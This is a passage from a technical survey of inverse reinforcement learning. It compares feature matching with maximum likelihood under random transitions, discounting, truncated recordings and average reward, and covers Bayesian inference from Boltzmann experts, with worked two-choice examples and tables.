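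The first two terms on the right are the feature-matching loss for a single trajectory. A feature count depends on both the expert's choices and chance in the environment, and the residual corrects for chance. For example, an expert who lands by luck in a state with a high value of some feature gets a high count for it. The residual stops the observer from treating that luck as evidence that the expert values the feature.

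In the random two-choice example with β = 1, state R has soft value 0, so action a has value ½ ln(1 + e^θ). The expert chooses a with probability 0.586 at θ = 0 and 2/3 at θ = ln 3. The residual is +½ ln(1 + e^θ) if the expert reaches L and −½ ln(1 + e^θ) if it reaches R. The last column again assumes equal prior odds.

| Trajectory | Probability if θ = 0 | Probability if θ = ln 3 | Residual if θ = 0 | Residual if θ = ln 3 | Posterior for ln 3 |
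|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| b | 0.414 | 0.333 | 0 | 0 | 0.446 |
| a, L, c | 0.146 | 0.250 | 0.347 | 0.693 | 0.631 |
| a, L, d | 0.146 | 0.083 | 0.347 | 0.693 | 0.363 |
| a, R, e | 0.293 | 0.333 | −0.347 | −0.693 | 0.532 |

Three of these trajectories have a count of 0, but they now lead to three different posteriors. Landing in R raises the probability of ln 3 slightly above one half, because the expert chose the only action that could lead to the feature and was then unlucky. Declining the feature in L is the strongest evidence against liking it. If the observer treated the feature-matching loss as the negative log-likelihood, all three would give 0.446, the answer for b.

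The differences grow quickly with more data. Ten recordings of b give a posterior of about 0.10 for ln 3, ten of (a, L, d) give 0.004, and ten of (a, R, e) give 0.78.

### When feature matching is maximum likelihood

The residual has an expected value of zero given the current state and action, because the next state really does follow T. This is true whatever policy the expert follows. Averaging the decomposition over the expert's exact behaviour therefore gives

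J(θ) − θ·μ_E = β × (expected negative log-likelihood).

At the population level, feature matching and maximum likelihood are the same problem in both deterministic and random environments. If the expert isn't soft-optimal for any θ, both select the weights whose soft-optimal policy has the smallest Kullback–Leibler divergence from the expert's behaviour. Gleave and Toyer also derive the population result. They warn that the step that removes the residual is invalid for a finite sample, but consider it a reasonable approximation for a large one.

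The random two-choice example shows how far apart the two estimates can be. Suppose the expert has θ = ln 3 and the observer has 24 recordings. The expert chose b 8 times and a 16 times, and took c in three quarters of its visits to L. These are exactly the choice frequencies that θ = ln 3 predicts. The table varies only how often a happened to lead to L.

| Visits to L and R | Average feature count | Feature-matching estimate of θ | Maximum-likelihood estimate of θ |
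|---|---|---|---|
| 12 and 4 | 0.375 | 2.71 | 1.10 |
| 8 and 8 | 0.250 | 1.10 | 1.10 |
| 4 and 12 | 0.125 | −0.25 | 1.10 |

In the last row, unlucky transitions cause feature matching to give a slightly negative estimate of θ, although the expert takes the feature at three opportunities out of four. A split at least as uneven as 12 to 4, in either direction, happens in about 8% of samples with 16 choices of a. With still better luck, the average can reach 1/2, the highest expected value any policy can achieve, and then no finite θ minimises the loss. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour avoid this by limiting the length of θ. As the sample grows, both estimates approach ln 3.

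Their equivalence theorem gives the general result, in two parts. They call two minimisation problems equivalent if their candidates can be matched one to one so that one loss is an increasing function of the other. A solution to either problem then gives a solution to the other. Here they count rewards with the same soft-optimal policy as one candidate.

- Start with any set of rewards. Minimising the feature-matching loss over them is equivalent to maximising the likelihood over their soft-optimal policies at the population level. At the sample level, the theorem gives equivalence if the transitions and the starting state are deterministic.
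- Start instead with a set of policies, and give each policy p the reward β log p(a | s). The two problems are then equivalent at both levels, even in a random environment.

The second part works because a policy is soft-optimal when the reward is its own log-probabilities, with V = 0 in every state, so there is no residual. This does little to help an observer who wants to keep only feature counts, because log p usually includes a normaliser that varies by state, as it did for the expert who ignores the future.

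### Convexity

Feature matching has a convex loss, which makes it easier to compute and may explain some of its popularity. For each fixed policy π, θ·μ(π) + βH(π) is an affine function of θ. J is the maximum of these functions, so it is convex, and it stays convex after subtracting the linear term θ·μ̂. If the loss has a minimum, a learner can find it by gradient descent without getting stuck in a worse local one.

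In a deterministic environment, the negative log-likelihood is also convex, and it remains so if only the starting state is random. With random transitions it need not be convex, as Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour show with a two-step example. At the first step, the expert chooses between an action that always leads to state Y and a gamble that leads to X or Y with equal probability. Neither action has a reward. At the second step, the expert chooses between an action with zero reward and one with reward θ_X in state X or θ_Y in state Y. The data consist of one demonstration, in which the expert gambled, landed in Y and took the action with reward θ_Y.

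| (θ_X, θ_Y) | Negative log-likelihood |
|---|---|
| (2, 4) | 1.292 |
| (−1, 3), the midpoint | 1.643 |
| (−4, 2) | 1.480 |

A convex function cannot be higher at the midpoint than at both ends. The recording is unlikely when Y is much more valuable than X, since the expert could have reached Y with certainty. At (2, 4), X is fairly good, so the gamble risks less. At (−4, 2), X is worse than at the midpoint, but the expert can avoid most of the harm by taking the alternative available at X, and Y is also worth less. The gap between the soft values of Y and X is 1.9 at (2, 4), 2.1 at (−4, 2), and 2.7 at the midpoint.

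An observer in a random environment must therefore choose between a convex loss that includes the randomness of the transitions and a likelihood that excludes it but may be hard to maximise. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour leave open whether any method can be both statistically optimal and computationally practical in this setting, even with small finite sets of states and actions. With a single weight, as in the two-choice example, the observer can try a range of values.

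### Sufficiency from tilted luck

There is a way to keep the feature count exactly sufficient in a random environment, which is to use a different model of the trajectories. In the deterministic case, a trajectory's probability was proportional to exp(θ·f(τ)) (again with β = 1). The 2008 trajectory model extends to random environments if this weight also includes the probability of the transitions:

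P(τ | θ) = [I(s₀) Πₜ T(sₜ₊₁ | sₜ, aₜ)] · exp(θ·f(τ)) / Z(θ),

where Z(θ) makes the probabilities sum to 1. The bracket does not involve θ, so the Fisher–Neyman factorisation holds at once with the feature count as the statistic.

The trouble is that the exponential acts on whole trajectories, including the parts the expert doesn't control. In the random two-choice example, the weights at θ = ln 3 are 1 for b, 3/2 for (a, L, c), and 1/2 each for (a, L, d) and (a, R, e). Given that the expert chose a, the model's probability of reaching L is therefore

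(3/2 + 1/2)/(3/2 + 1/2 + 1/2) = 0.8,

although the environment makes it 0.5. The model has tilted the coin towards the outcome the expert wants. Even at θ = 0 the probability is 2/3, because two trajectories pass through L and only one through R.

Under this model, all three trajectories with a count of 0 give θ = ln 3 the same posterior probability, 5/12 (about 0.417), whereas the correct values are 0.446, 0.363 and 0.532. More data do not correct the error. A soft-optimal expert with θ = ln 3 has μ_E = 1/4, and fitting the trajectory model to that exact value gives θ = ln(4/3), about 0.29 instead of 1.10. The estimate is too low because the model implies that the expert can influence the coin, and an expert with θ = ln 3 who could do so would collect more of the feature.

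Gleave and Toyer warn against this extension because it implies risk-seeking behaviour. In their example, simplified from one in Ziebart's thesis, an agent can take a long, safe path to a goal or a shortcut that reaches the goal half the time and otherwise leads to a state with reward −100. The model treats the agent as able to choose the shortcut's good outcome for a small fixed penalty, given by the logarithm of that outcome's probability. With a low enough discount factor, it predicts that the agent will prefer the shortcut, although the safe path always has the higher expected return.

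An undiscounted variant shows how large the mistake is. Suppose the goal is worth 1 and the longer, safe path carries a penalty of 1, so its return is 0. The shortcut has return 1 or −100 with equal probability. The weights are 1 for the safe path, e/2 ≈ 1.36 for the lucky shortcut and almost 0 for the unlucky one, so under the model the agent takes the shortcut 58% of the time. A soft-optimal expert would essentially never take it, because its expected return is −49.5.

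The more serious problem for an observer inferring the reward is that the size of the penalty hardly matters in this model. If the penalty changes from −100 to −5, the probability of taking the shortcut stays at 58%, whereas a soft-optimal expert would go from almost never taking it to taking it about 12% of the time. An observer who repeatedly saw an expert avoid the shortcut would therefore learn almost nothing about how bad the feared outcome is.

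## Discounted and undiscounted sums

The likelihood calculations so far used γ = 1, so a feature counted the same whenever it occurred. Many methods discount instead, and papers differ on which sum to keep. Abbeel and Ng discount their feature counts, as do Rawat and Rust in their account of maximum causal entropy. Bogert and Doshi add up features without discounting. Arora, Doshi and Banerjee (2018), in *A Framework and Method for Online Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, discount, and multiply even the first step by γ. The last two papers share Doshi as an author, and both call their sum a sufficient statistic.

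The extra γ on the first step is harmless because it rescales every count equally. Whether to discount at all matters much more. Suppose one trajectory has one unit of a feature immediately, and another has two units two steps later. Their undiscounted counts are 1 and 2, but at γ = 0.5 their discounted counts are 1 and 0.5, so the two sums rank the trajectories in opposite orders.

To match the expert's return, a learner should sum features with the same discounting as the expert's objective. Suppose the expert discounts at γ = 0.5 and collects one unit of the rewarded feature immediately. A learner that collects one unit two steps later matches the undiscounted sum but earns only a quarter of the expert's return.

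Assuming the wrong discount factor can reverse the sign of the inferred weight. Suppose an optimal expert chooses one unit of a feature now over two units two steps later. An expert with a positive weight θ on the feature would make this choice if γ were below about 0.71. An observer who assumes γ = 1 would conclude that θ cannot be positive, because an expert with positive θ would have waited. Giwa and Lee (2021) argue that existing algorithms have mostly neglected this problem, and they propose a maximum-entropy method that learns the discount factor and the reward together. An observer who has kept only feature counts discounted at one assumed rate cannot recompute them at another.

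### The likelihood of a discounting expert

Inferring θ from a likelihood is harder, because neither sum is sufficient. For a soft-optimal expert with γ below 1, the soft Bellman recursion multiplies the expected value of the next state by γ. Each recorded choice therefore contributes

β log π_θ(aₜ | sₜ) = θ·φ(sₜ, aₜ) + γ Σ_s′ T(s′ | sₜ, aₜ) V(s′) − V(sₜ).

The transition residual δₜ is the value of the state the expert reached minus the value it could expect, so the middle term equals γV(sₜ₊₁) − γδₜ. When the steps are added up, the value of each later state appears once with a factor of γ and once with a factor of −1. With γ = 1 these cancel. With γ below 1 they leave a remainder:

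β log P(τ | θ) = θ·f₁(τ) − V(s₀) − γ Σₜ δₜ − (1 − γ) Σₜ≥₁ V(sₜ).

As before, the left side leaves out the starting and transition probabilities. The last term, the discount residual, arises because the expert multiplies a future state's value by γ when choosing whether to go there, but uses the full value on arrival.

The features in this formula are undiscounted, even though the expert discounts future rewards, because at each step the expert gives full weight to the current features. But the undiscounted count isn't sufficient either, because the discount residual depends on θ and on which states the expert visited. This residual remains even in a deterministic environment, where every δₜ is zero.

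The deterministic two-choice example shows the effect. With β = 1, γ = 1/2 and θ = ln 3, the soft value of L is ln 4, so action a is worth half that, ln 2, and b is worth 0. The expert chooses a with probability 2/3 and then c with probability 3/4. The last column again assumes equal prior odds on the two hypotheses.

| Trajectory | Undiscounted count | Discounted count | Probability if θ = 0 | Probability if θ = ln 3 | Posterior for ln 3 |
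|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| b | 0 | 0 | 0.414 | 1/3 | 0.446 |
| a, L, c | 1 | 1/2 | 0.293 | 1/2 | 0.631 |
| a, L, d | 0 | 0 | 0.293 | 1/6 | 0.363 |

The trajectory that ends at once (b) and the one that declines the feature (a, L, d) both have a feature count of 0, whether or not the sum is discounted. The second trajectory is 0.71 times as likely as the first when θ = 0 and half as likely when θ = ln 3. Because this ratio depends on θ, a sufficient statistic must have different values for the two trajectories, so neither sum is sufficient.

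In a deterministic environment, the undiscounted count becomes sufficient if the observer also keeps the starting states and the number of visits to each state. At γ = 0, the formula becomes the likelihood of the expert who ignores the future, whose normalisers also required visit counts. For γ between 0 and 1 inclusive, only γ = 1 makes the visit counts unnecessary in every deterministic problem.

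### What feature matching estimates

Many algorithms nevertheless fit θ by matching discounted counts. Rawat and Rust state that the gradient of the ordinary log-likelihood is the difference between the expert's discounted feature counts and the model's, but this is not generally true for γ below 1. For a single recording of (a, L, d) at θ = ln 3, their formula gives 0 − 1/4 = −1/4, while differentiating the log of the actual probability gives −5/8.

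The table shows how this affects estimates. Each row has 12 recordings from the deterministic example with γ = 1/2, and the expert takes the feature in 6 of them.

| Recordings of b | Recordings of a, L, c | Recordings of a, L, d | Feature-matching estimate of θ | Maximum-likelihood estimate of θ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 6 | 0 | 1.10 | 1.57 |
| 4 | 6 | 2 | 1.10 | 1.10 |
| 0 | 6 | 6 | 1.10 | 0.48 |

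Feature matching gives ln 3 every time because the average count never changes. Maximum likelihood also uses the choices where the expert didn't take the feature. An expert who declines the feature half the time at L probably likes it less than one who always takes it there.

If the expert is soft-optimal with the assumed γ, the frequencies approach those in the middle row as the recordings accumulate, and the two estimates converge to the same value. Otherwise, the estimates can differ even with unlimited data. For example, the expert who always chooses a and then flips a coin produces the frequencies in the last row, which give one estimate of 1.10 and another of 0.48. When γ = 1, by contrast, feature matching and maximum likelihood are the same problem at the population level for any expert.

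### The discounted likelihood

Gleave and Toyer restore the link between feature matching and likelihood by changing the likelihood. Their discounted likelihood raises the probability of each action to the power γᵗ:

L_γ(τ) = I(s₀) Πₜ T(sₜ₊₁ | sₜ, aₜ) π_θ(aₜ | sₜ)^(γᵗ).

Taking logarithms multiplies each step's contribution by γᵗ. The value of a later state now appears with the factors γᵗ⁺¹ and −γᵗ⁺¹, so it cancels again. Leaving out the starting and transition probabilities, the result is

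β log L_γ(τ) = θ·f_γ(τ) − V(s₀) − Σₜ γᵗ⁺¹ δₜ.

In a deterministic environment with a fixed start, L_γ depends on the trajectory only through its discounted count. In a stochastic environment, the residuals average to zero at the population level, so minimising the feature-matching loss with discounted counts is equivalent to maximising the expected log of L_γ.

Gleave and Toyer point out that L_γ is not a normalised probability distribution when γ is below 1. In the two-choice example at θ = ln 3, its values are 1/3 for b, 0.577 for taking the feature and 1/3 for declining it, which add up to about 1.24. The total changes with θ, falling to 1.21 at θ = ln 8.

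Maximising L_γ is still reasonable. Raising a choice's probability to a power below 1 gives that choice less weight as evidence, and a weighted log-likelihood still peaks at the true θ on average if the model is right. But the weights discard information. At γ = 0.95, a choice 60 steps into a recording has a weight of about 0.05, although a soft-optimal expert's late choices reveal its preferences just as well as its early ones. A Bayesian observer who used L_γ as an ordinary likelihood would also get the wrong posterior. Taking the feature would raise the probability of ln 3 to 0.58 instead of 0.63, and declining it would give 0.446 instead of 0.363.

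An observer could instead divide L_γ by its total over all trajectories. In a deterministic environment, this gives a proper exponential family in which the probability of a trajectory is proportional to exp(θ·f_γ(τ)/β), and discounted counts are exactly sufficient. But this distribution describes a different expert, whose rewards shrink by a factor of γ at each step while the weight on entropy stays the same. At γ = 0.95, its rewards after 60 steps have shrunk about 22-fold, so it chooses almost at random. A soft-optimal expert in Gleave and Toyer's sense discounts the entropy along with the reward, so it behaves the same way in a given state no matter when it gets there. In the two-choice example at γ = 1/2, the expert with shrinking rewards takes c in L with probability 0.63, compared with 0.75 for the soft-optimal expert.

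Arora and colleagues use this version. They maximise the undiscounted entropy of whole trajectories while matching discounted counts, which leads to the same exponential form. Their claim of sufficiency is therefore correct for their model when the observer sees complete trajectories. They focus on cases where part of each trajectory is hidden, as when a robot watches guards from a fixed position and can't see the whole patrol. Their method fills the gaps by averaging over possible missing parts using its current estimate of θ. The completed count then depends on that estimate as well as on the data, so it isn't strictly a statistic. Counts carried over from an earlier session, for example, may depend on an estimate of θ that the method has since revised.

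### Discounting as random termination

There is another way to read a discount factor, which also explains where the discount residual comes from. Suppose that nothing is discounted, but that after every step the episode continues with probability γ and otherwise ends. The chance of ending does not depend on the state or the action. Step t then takes place with probability γᵗ, so the expected undiscounted count is

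Σₜ γᵗ E[φ(sₜ, aₜ)],

which is the discounted feature expectation of the original process. The same argument applies to the entropy of the expert's choices. A soft-optimal expert who discounts at γ therefore chooses exactly like one who doesn't discount but faces a 1 − γ chance of the end after every step.

The catch is that random endings make every environment random, including a deterministic one. Landing in a state now requires the luck of not having ended first. An expert about to move to s′ could expect only γ times V(s′), because the end has value 0, so its transition residual on arrival is

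V(s′) − γV(s′) = (1 − γ)V(s′).

This is the discount residual for that step. In a random environment, the residual also includes the usual γδₜ. The general formula for γ below 1 is therefore the undiscounted formula with survival treated as one of the chance outcomes the expert faces.

The two versions of the two-choice example illustrate this. Landing in R is in effect a random ending with probability 1/2, so the random version without discounting matches the deterministic version at γ = 1/2. Both versions therefore give the same posteriors of 0.446, 0.631 and 0.363.

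If recordings end at random in this way, the observer can estimate the discounted expectation by averaging undiscounted counts. This average does not estimate the discounted expectation if the expert discounts but the recordings continue without random stopping.

Many real episodes end because of what the agent does, such as when a robot falls over or a car arrives, and these endings are not equivalent to discounting. Stopping the feature count at the end of the episode assigns zero reward to everything afterwards, and Gleave and Toyer warn that implementations often make this assumption implicitly. If the learned reward is positive at every step, the learner gets more reward by keeping the episode going, whatever the demonstrations contained. They cite an observation by Kostrikov and colleagues that in Hopper, a simulated hopping robot, a fixed reward for every step before the episode ends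 is enough to produce behaviour that looks competent. An algorithm can therefore seem to have learned the expert's reward when it has only learned to keep the robot upright.

One remedy is to treat the episode as continuing forever in an end state and to learn a reward for that state. This adds a feature that equals 1 in the end state, and its discounted count is γᵀ/(1 − γ) for an episode that ends after T steps. Gleave and Toyer recommend comparing algorithms on episodes of fixed length, which avoids the problem.

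### Keeping more than one discount factor

An observer who doesn't know the expert's γ could keep the average count at several discount factors. Over T steps, write mₜ for the expected feature vector at step t. The feature expectation at discount factor γ is

μ_γ = m₀ + γm₁ + γ²m₂ + … + γᵀ⁻¹m_T₋₁,

a polynomial in γ of degree T − 1. Its values at T distinct discount factors determine all its coefficients, so T such summaries recover the expected features at every step. From these, the observer can compute the expected count at any other discount factor.

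Take the trajectory with two units of the feature two steps after the start. Its counts at γ = 0, 1/2 and 1 are 0, 1/2 and 2. For three steps, solving the equations gives

m₁ = 4μ_½ − 3μ₀ − μ₁ and m₂ = 2μ₀ − 4μ_½ + 2μ₁,

which are 0 and 2, as they should be.

If the averages are sampled or rounded, the recovery quickly becomes useless as the number of steps grows. In the three-step case, an error of 0.01 in μ_½ alone changes both m₁ and m₂ by 0.04. With ten steps and ten equally spaced discount factors from 0 to 1, an error in the discounted count at γ = 4/9 causes errors in the recovered averages whose absolute values sum to about four million times the original error. It would be better for the observer to store the average feature vector at each step, which also takes T vectors and doesn't require solving any equations.

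Per-step averages determine the return for every discount factor, but they aren't a sufficient statistic for θ. In the two-choice example, b and (a, L, d) both have a feature of 0 at every step, so no discount factor or combination of discount factors can distinguish them.

### Recordings that stop early

Abbeel and Ng's rule for truncating endless trajectories relies on a simple bound. If every feature lies between 0 and 1, cutting a recording after H steps lowers each discounted count by at most

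Σₜ≥H γᵗ = γᴴ/(1 − γ).

For γ = 0.95 and H = 60, this is about 0.92 out of a possible 20. If episodes ended at random with probability 1 − γ after each step, 4.6% of them would continue beyond step 60, for another 20 steps on average.

This error is never positive, so collecting more recordings of the same length doesn't average it away. If the learner computes its own feature expectation over the same 60 steps, the two expectations are comparable, but the learner's return may still differ from the expert's by up to 0.92 times the sum of the absolute weights, because the two policies might diverge after step 60.

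Unlike a discounted count, an undiscounted count can grow without bound as the recording gets longer. A feature that occurs at every step has a count of 60 in a 60-step recording and 600 in a 600-step one. The observer therefore needs recordings of a fixed length, a task that actually ends, or a way to divide the count by length.

When a recording stops early, the probabilities of the recorded choices are still exact, because π_θ already takes the whole future into account. But summing their logarithms leaves an extra term, γV(s_H), for the state where the recording stopped. Even with γ = 1 and no randomness, the feature count of a truncated recording is therefore not sufficient unless the observer also keeps its last state.

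If a recording of the deterministic two-choice example with γ = 1 stops just after the expert moves to L, its feature count is 0, the same as for b. The expert chooses a with probability 2/3 if θ = 0 and 4/5 if θ = ln 3. With equal prior probabilities for these two values, the truncated recording gives θ = ln 3 a posterior probability of 0.55, while a complete recording of b gives it 0.375. This assumes that the recording stopped for a reason unrelated to θ. If the camera failed whenever the expert was about to take the feature, the inference would also have to model that failure.

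### Average reward

Some tasks, such as patrolling a building or running a network, have no natural end and no reason to discount. Their undiscounted totals grow without limit, so the usual objective is the long-run average reward per step. For a linear reward this is θ·μ̄, where μ̄ is the long-run average of the features, so the return-matching guarantee still holds with μ̄ in place of μ.

The average does not depend on what happens during a finite start-up period. An agent that needs 1,000 steps to reach a state where a feature is always 1 has the same μ̄ as an agent that begins there, but at γ = 0.99 their discounted counts are about 0.004 and 100. As γ approaches 1, (1 − γ)μ_γ approaches μ̄, so an expert with very little discounting is close to the average-reward case.

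Alkır, Saldı and colleagues (2026), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Mean-Field Games with Average Reward*, develop this case for very large populations. In a mean-field game, each agent responds to the overall distribution of the other agents' states and not to any individual. The observer looks for the policy with the highest long-run causal entropy that matches the expert's average features. The policy must also keep the population's distribution where the expert's behaviour keeps it, so the observer needs that whole distribution as well as the feature averages. (In 2023, Wu and colleagues had treated the single-agent problem, which has no such requirement.)

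Without discounting, the long-run averages might not exist or depend on where the agent started. Alkır and colleagues rule out both problems by assuming that under every policy the process settles into a single long-run distribution. One sufficiently long recording then gives accurate averages. Their analysis is at the population level, so it treats the expert's averages as known.

Computing the soft-optimal policy also becomes harder. The soft Bellman recursion can use κ(θ), the best long-run average of reward plus β times entropy:

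V(s) + κ(θ) = β log Σ_a exp([θ·φ(s, a) + Σ_s′ T(s′ | s, a) V(s′)]/β).

Adding the same constant to every V changes nothing, so only differences in value have meaning. With γ below 1, each pass through the recursion multiplies any error by at most γ, which guarantees a single solution. Without discounting, there is no such guarantee. Alkır and colleagues restore it by subtracting from the transition probabilities a part that all states and actions share. For example, if every action has at least a 10% chance of sending the agent back to base, removing that 10% leaves probabilities that add up to 0.9. Errors then shrink as they would with a discount factor of 0.9, although the expert doesn't discount. In two numerical examples, one on the spread of malware and one on consumer choice, they recovered policies close to the expert's.

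The average-reward recursion also gives a likelihood. Adding up n recorded steps, again without the starting and transition probabilities, gives

β log P(τ | θ) = θ·f₁(τ) − nκ(θ) + V(sₙ) − V(s₀) − Σₜ δₜ.

The undiscounted case has no discount residual. In a deterministic environment where the expert's behaviour has a single long-run distribution, the undiscounted feature total, the number of steps, and the first and last states are together sufficient for θ. If the environment is also finite, the two V terms stay bounded as the recording gets longer, so nearly all the evidence in a long recording is in the average feature vector and the length. With random transitions, the δₜ terms remain, and the observer again needs to know which outcomes were due to chance.

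## Bayesian inference from Boltzmann choices

The standard model in Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning is the Boltzmann expert. The total feature count is not a sufficient statistic for a Boltzmann expert's demonstrations, even in a deterministic environment without discounting, where the count is sufficient for a soft-optimal expert.

Ramachandran and Amir introduced the Bayesian approach in 2007. Instead of looking for a single best reward, they start with a prior distribution over rewards and treat each recorded action as evidence that updates it. With a linear reward, the probability that the expert picks action a in state s is

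π_θ(a | s) = exp(α Q∗(s, a)) / Z_s(θ), where Z_s(θ) = Σ_b exp(α Q∗(s, b)).

Here Q∗ is the optimal action value under θ, and α measures how reliably the expert picks good actions. At α = 0 the expert chooses at random, and as α grows its choices approach optimal ones.

The prior represents what the observer knows apart from the demonstrations. Ramachandran and Amir suggest a uniform prior if the observer knows nothing else, a Gaussian or Laplace prior if most states probably have little reward, and a U-shaped Beta prior if a few goal states have high rewards and the rest have low ones. In simulated adventure games, where similar situations tend to have similar rewards, a prior that linked neighbouring states gave more accurate estimates than priors that treated every state separately.

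### Mistakes the expert does not foresee

In the deterministic two-choice example with α = 1, γ = 1 and θ = ln 3, a Boltzmann expert in L takes c with probability 3/4, as does a soft-optimal expert with β = 1. The two differ at the start. The Boltzmann expert values its actions as if all its later choices will be optimal, so it values L at ln 3, about 1.10, the best return available there, and chooses a with probability 3/4. Its average return from L is only 0.82, because it takes c there only three times out of four.

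The soft-optimal expert values L at ln 4, about 1.39, which is the same 0.82 plus 0.56 for the entropy of its choice, so it chooses a more often, with probability 4/5. At θ = 0, the Boltzmann expert is indifferent between a and b, while the soft-optimal expert still prefers a.

The soft-optimal expert plans for its own randomness, but this does not make it cautious. It could always follow a deterministic optimal policy, which earns the optimal value with no entropy bonus, so its soft value for a state is never below the optimal value. Neither model describes a person who avoids a path along a cliff because they know they sometimes choose badly.

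### Why the feature count is not sufficient

With equal prior odds on the two hypotheses, the deterministic example gives these posteriors:

| Trajectory | Feature count | Probability if θ = 0 | Probability if θ = ln 3 | Posterior for ln 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| b | 0 | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/3 |
| a, L, c | 1 | 1/4 | 9/16 | 9/13 |
| a, L, d | 0 | 1/4 | 3/16 | 3/7 |

Ending the episode at once (b) and going to L and then declining the feature (a, L, d) both give a feature count of 0, but they lead to different posteriors. Choosing b is evidence against θ = ln 3. Declining the feature at L is also evidence against it, but the earlier choice to go to L is evidence for it and partly offsets this. Ten recordings of b lower the posterior probability of ln 3 to about 0.001, while ten of (a, L, d) lower it only to 0.053.

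To see where the cancellation fails, write W(s) = (1/α) log Z_s(θ) for the soft maximum of the action values. In a deterministic environment with γ = 1, adding up the log-probabilities of the choices gives

(1/α) log P(τ | θ) = θ·f(τ) − W(s₀) − Σₜ≥₁ [W(sₜ) − V∗(sₜ)].

When choosing an action that leads to a state, the Boltzmann expert values that state at V∗, the true maximum, but its choice probabilities in that state depend on the soft maximum W. A soft-optimal expert uses the soft maximum for both, so the terms cancel. For the Boltzmann expert, each later state leaves a gap between W and V∗ that depends on θ. In L, this gap is 0.69 at θ = 0 and 0.29 at θ = ln 3.

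With exact expectations, μ can still identify θ in this example, because a Boltzmann expert with θ ≥ 0 has μ = (e^θ/(1 + e^θ))², which rises with θ. At θ = ln 3, μ is 9/16. An observer who mistakenly used the soft-optimal model would fit θ = 0.94 to that value, however many recordings there were. Even under the right model, the average count from a finite sample loses evidence about θ. If the expert takes the feature in 9 of 16 recordings, the maximum-likelihood estimate of θ is 0.94 when the other seven are all b, and 1.27 when they are all (a, L, d).

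### Piecewise linear action values

For any fixed policy π, the action values are linear in θ, because Q_π(s, a) = θ·μ_π(s, a), where μ_π(s, a) stands for the successor features of π. The optimal value is the largest of these over the finitely many deterministic policies:

Q∗(s, a) = max_π θ·μ_π(s, a).

This function is piecewise linear and convex in θ, with a kink wherever the best policy changes. In the two-choice example, the value of L is max(θ, 0). Its kink is at θ = 0, where the best action in L changes from d to c.

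The log-likelihood of the demonstrations is, up to a constant,

α Σ_s,a N(s, a) Q∗(s, a) − Σ_s N(s) log Z_s(θ).

For all weight vectors θ that share an optimal policy π, the first term depends on the data only through Σ_s,a N(s, a) μ_π(s, a), a vector with one component per reward weight. This sum contains the features that an optimal agent would go on to collect rather than those the expert actually collected, and the observer needs a different sum for each optimal policy. As with the expert who ignores the future, the normalisers Z_s(θ) in the second term also require the number of visits to each state. The state-action counts are enough to compute both terms for every θ.

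In the two-choice example, nothing shorter will do. If the expert takes c n_c times and d n_d times in m recordings, the likelihood for θ ≥ 0 is

q^(2n_c + n_d) (1 − q)^(m − n_c), with q = e^θ/(1 + e^θ).

Different pairs (n_c, n_d) give likelihoods that are not proportional to each other, so the observer needs both numbers to learn a single weight. Together with m, these two numbers determine every state-action count.

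### PolicyWalk and the missing normaliser

The posterior has no simple formula, so Ramachandran and Amir sample from it with PolicyWalk. This is a form of Markov chain Monte Carlo, which moves through the possible rewards and spends more time where the posterior is higher. It starts with a random reward and its optimal policy, and then repeats three steps.

1. Propose a neighbouring reward on a fine grid.
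2. Compute the action values of the current policy under the proposed reward. If some action now beats the policy's own choice, update the policy, which usually takes little work because the reward has changed only slightly.
3. Move to the proposed reward with probability min(1, r), where r is the ratio of its posterior density to the current one.

Piecewise linearity makes the second step cheap, since the values are a linear function of the reward until the optimal policy changes.

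In the original paper, the ratio r leaves out the normalisers. Ramachandran and Amir write the likelihood of the whole data set as exp(α Σ Q∗)/Z and treat Z as a constant, although it depends on the reward. In the two-choice example, this makes the posterior probability of θ = ln 3 equal to 1/2 after b and 3/4 after (a, L, d), instead of the correct 1/3 and 3/7. No trajectory can lower the posterior probability of ln 3 in this version, because every action is worth at least as much under ln 3 as under 0.

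Rothkopf and Dimitrakakis (2011), in *Preference elicitation and inverse reinforcement learning*, call this an "ad hoc choice" and probably the weakest point of the method. They normalise the probabilities at each state and infer α along with the reward. They tested their sampler on random decision processes and mazes with simulated Boltzmann experts, and its policies consistently outperformed the expert. Syed and Schapire's game-playing algorithm, which uses only feature expectations, stayed close to the expert's performance but never exceeded it.

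A learner that infers the reward and then plans for itself, unlike one that matches μ_E, can avoid the expert's mistakes if it models them correctly. Rothkopf and Dimitrakakis's sampler had the right model because it assumed the same kind of expert that had produced the data.

### Fragments of demonstrations

Because the likelihood is a product over state-action pairs, each pair provides evidence even without the rest of its trajectory. Suppose an observer asks the expert what it would do in L, and it answers d. That answer has probability 1/2 if θ = 0 and 1/4 if θ = ln 3, so the posterior probability of θ = ln 3 is 1/3. If the observer instead learns only that the expert chose a at the start, the posterior probability is 3/5. The recorded feature total is 0 in both cases.

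The state-action pairs don't have to be consecutive. A camera that records a driver at a few scattered junctions gives valid evidence about θ, even though the recordings aren't enough to compute the feature count of any complete journey. The observer needs to know the expert's state at each recorded choice, and needs the dynamics to compute Q∗. If the observer doesn't control which states appear, the states the expert reaches are also evidence about θ, because they result from earlier choices. Inference that uses only the recorded choices ignores that evidence but remains valid, as long as whether a choice is recorded doesn't depend on what the expert chose.

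### Bounding the learner's loss

Anyone deploying a learned policy may want to know how far it could fall short of the best one. Brown and Niekum (2017), in *Efficient Probabilistic Performance Bounds for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, estimate this by using state-action pairs and feature expectations for different purposes. They first use the recorded pairs to sample weights from the posterior, scaled so that their absolute values sum to 1. For each sampled θ, they compute the loss of the policy π under evaluation,

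θ·(μ(π∗_θ) − μ(π)),

where π∗_θ is the best policy for θ. These feature expectations come from planning in the environment, not from the demonstrations. Brown and Niekum then sort the losses and report a value slightly above the 95th percentile, to allow for sampling error. With 495 samples, it is the 478th smallest loss.

Their baseline uses only feature expectations. It computes the largest difference in any single feature between μ(π) and μ̂, the average from the demonstrations. If the expert is optimal and μ̂ is exact, this difference is the worst possible loss over all allowed weights, by Hölder's inequality.

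They also compared their method with Syed and Schapire's theoretical guarantee on 200 random nine-by-nine grids with eight features and γ = 0.9. The expert was optimal, each demonstration lasted 100 steps, and Abbeel and Ng's projection algorithm produced the policy to evaluate. The table shows the average upper bounds on that policy's loss.

| Demonstrations | Posterior bound, 95th percentile | Posterior bound, 99th percentile | Syed and Schapire's bound |
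|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.94 | 1.14 | 142.59 |
| 5 | 0.25 | 0.29 | 63.77 |
| 9 | 0.13 | 0.15 | 47.53 |

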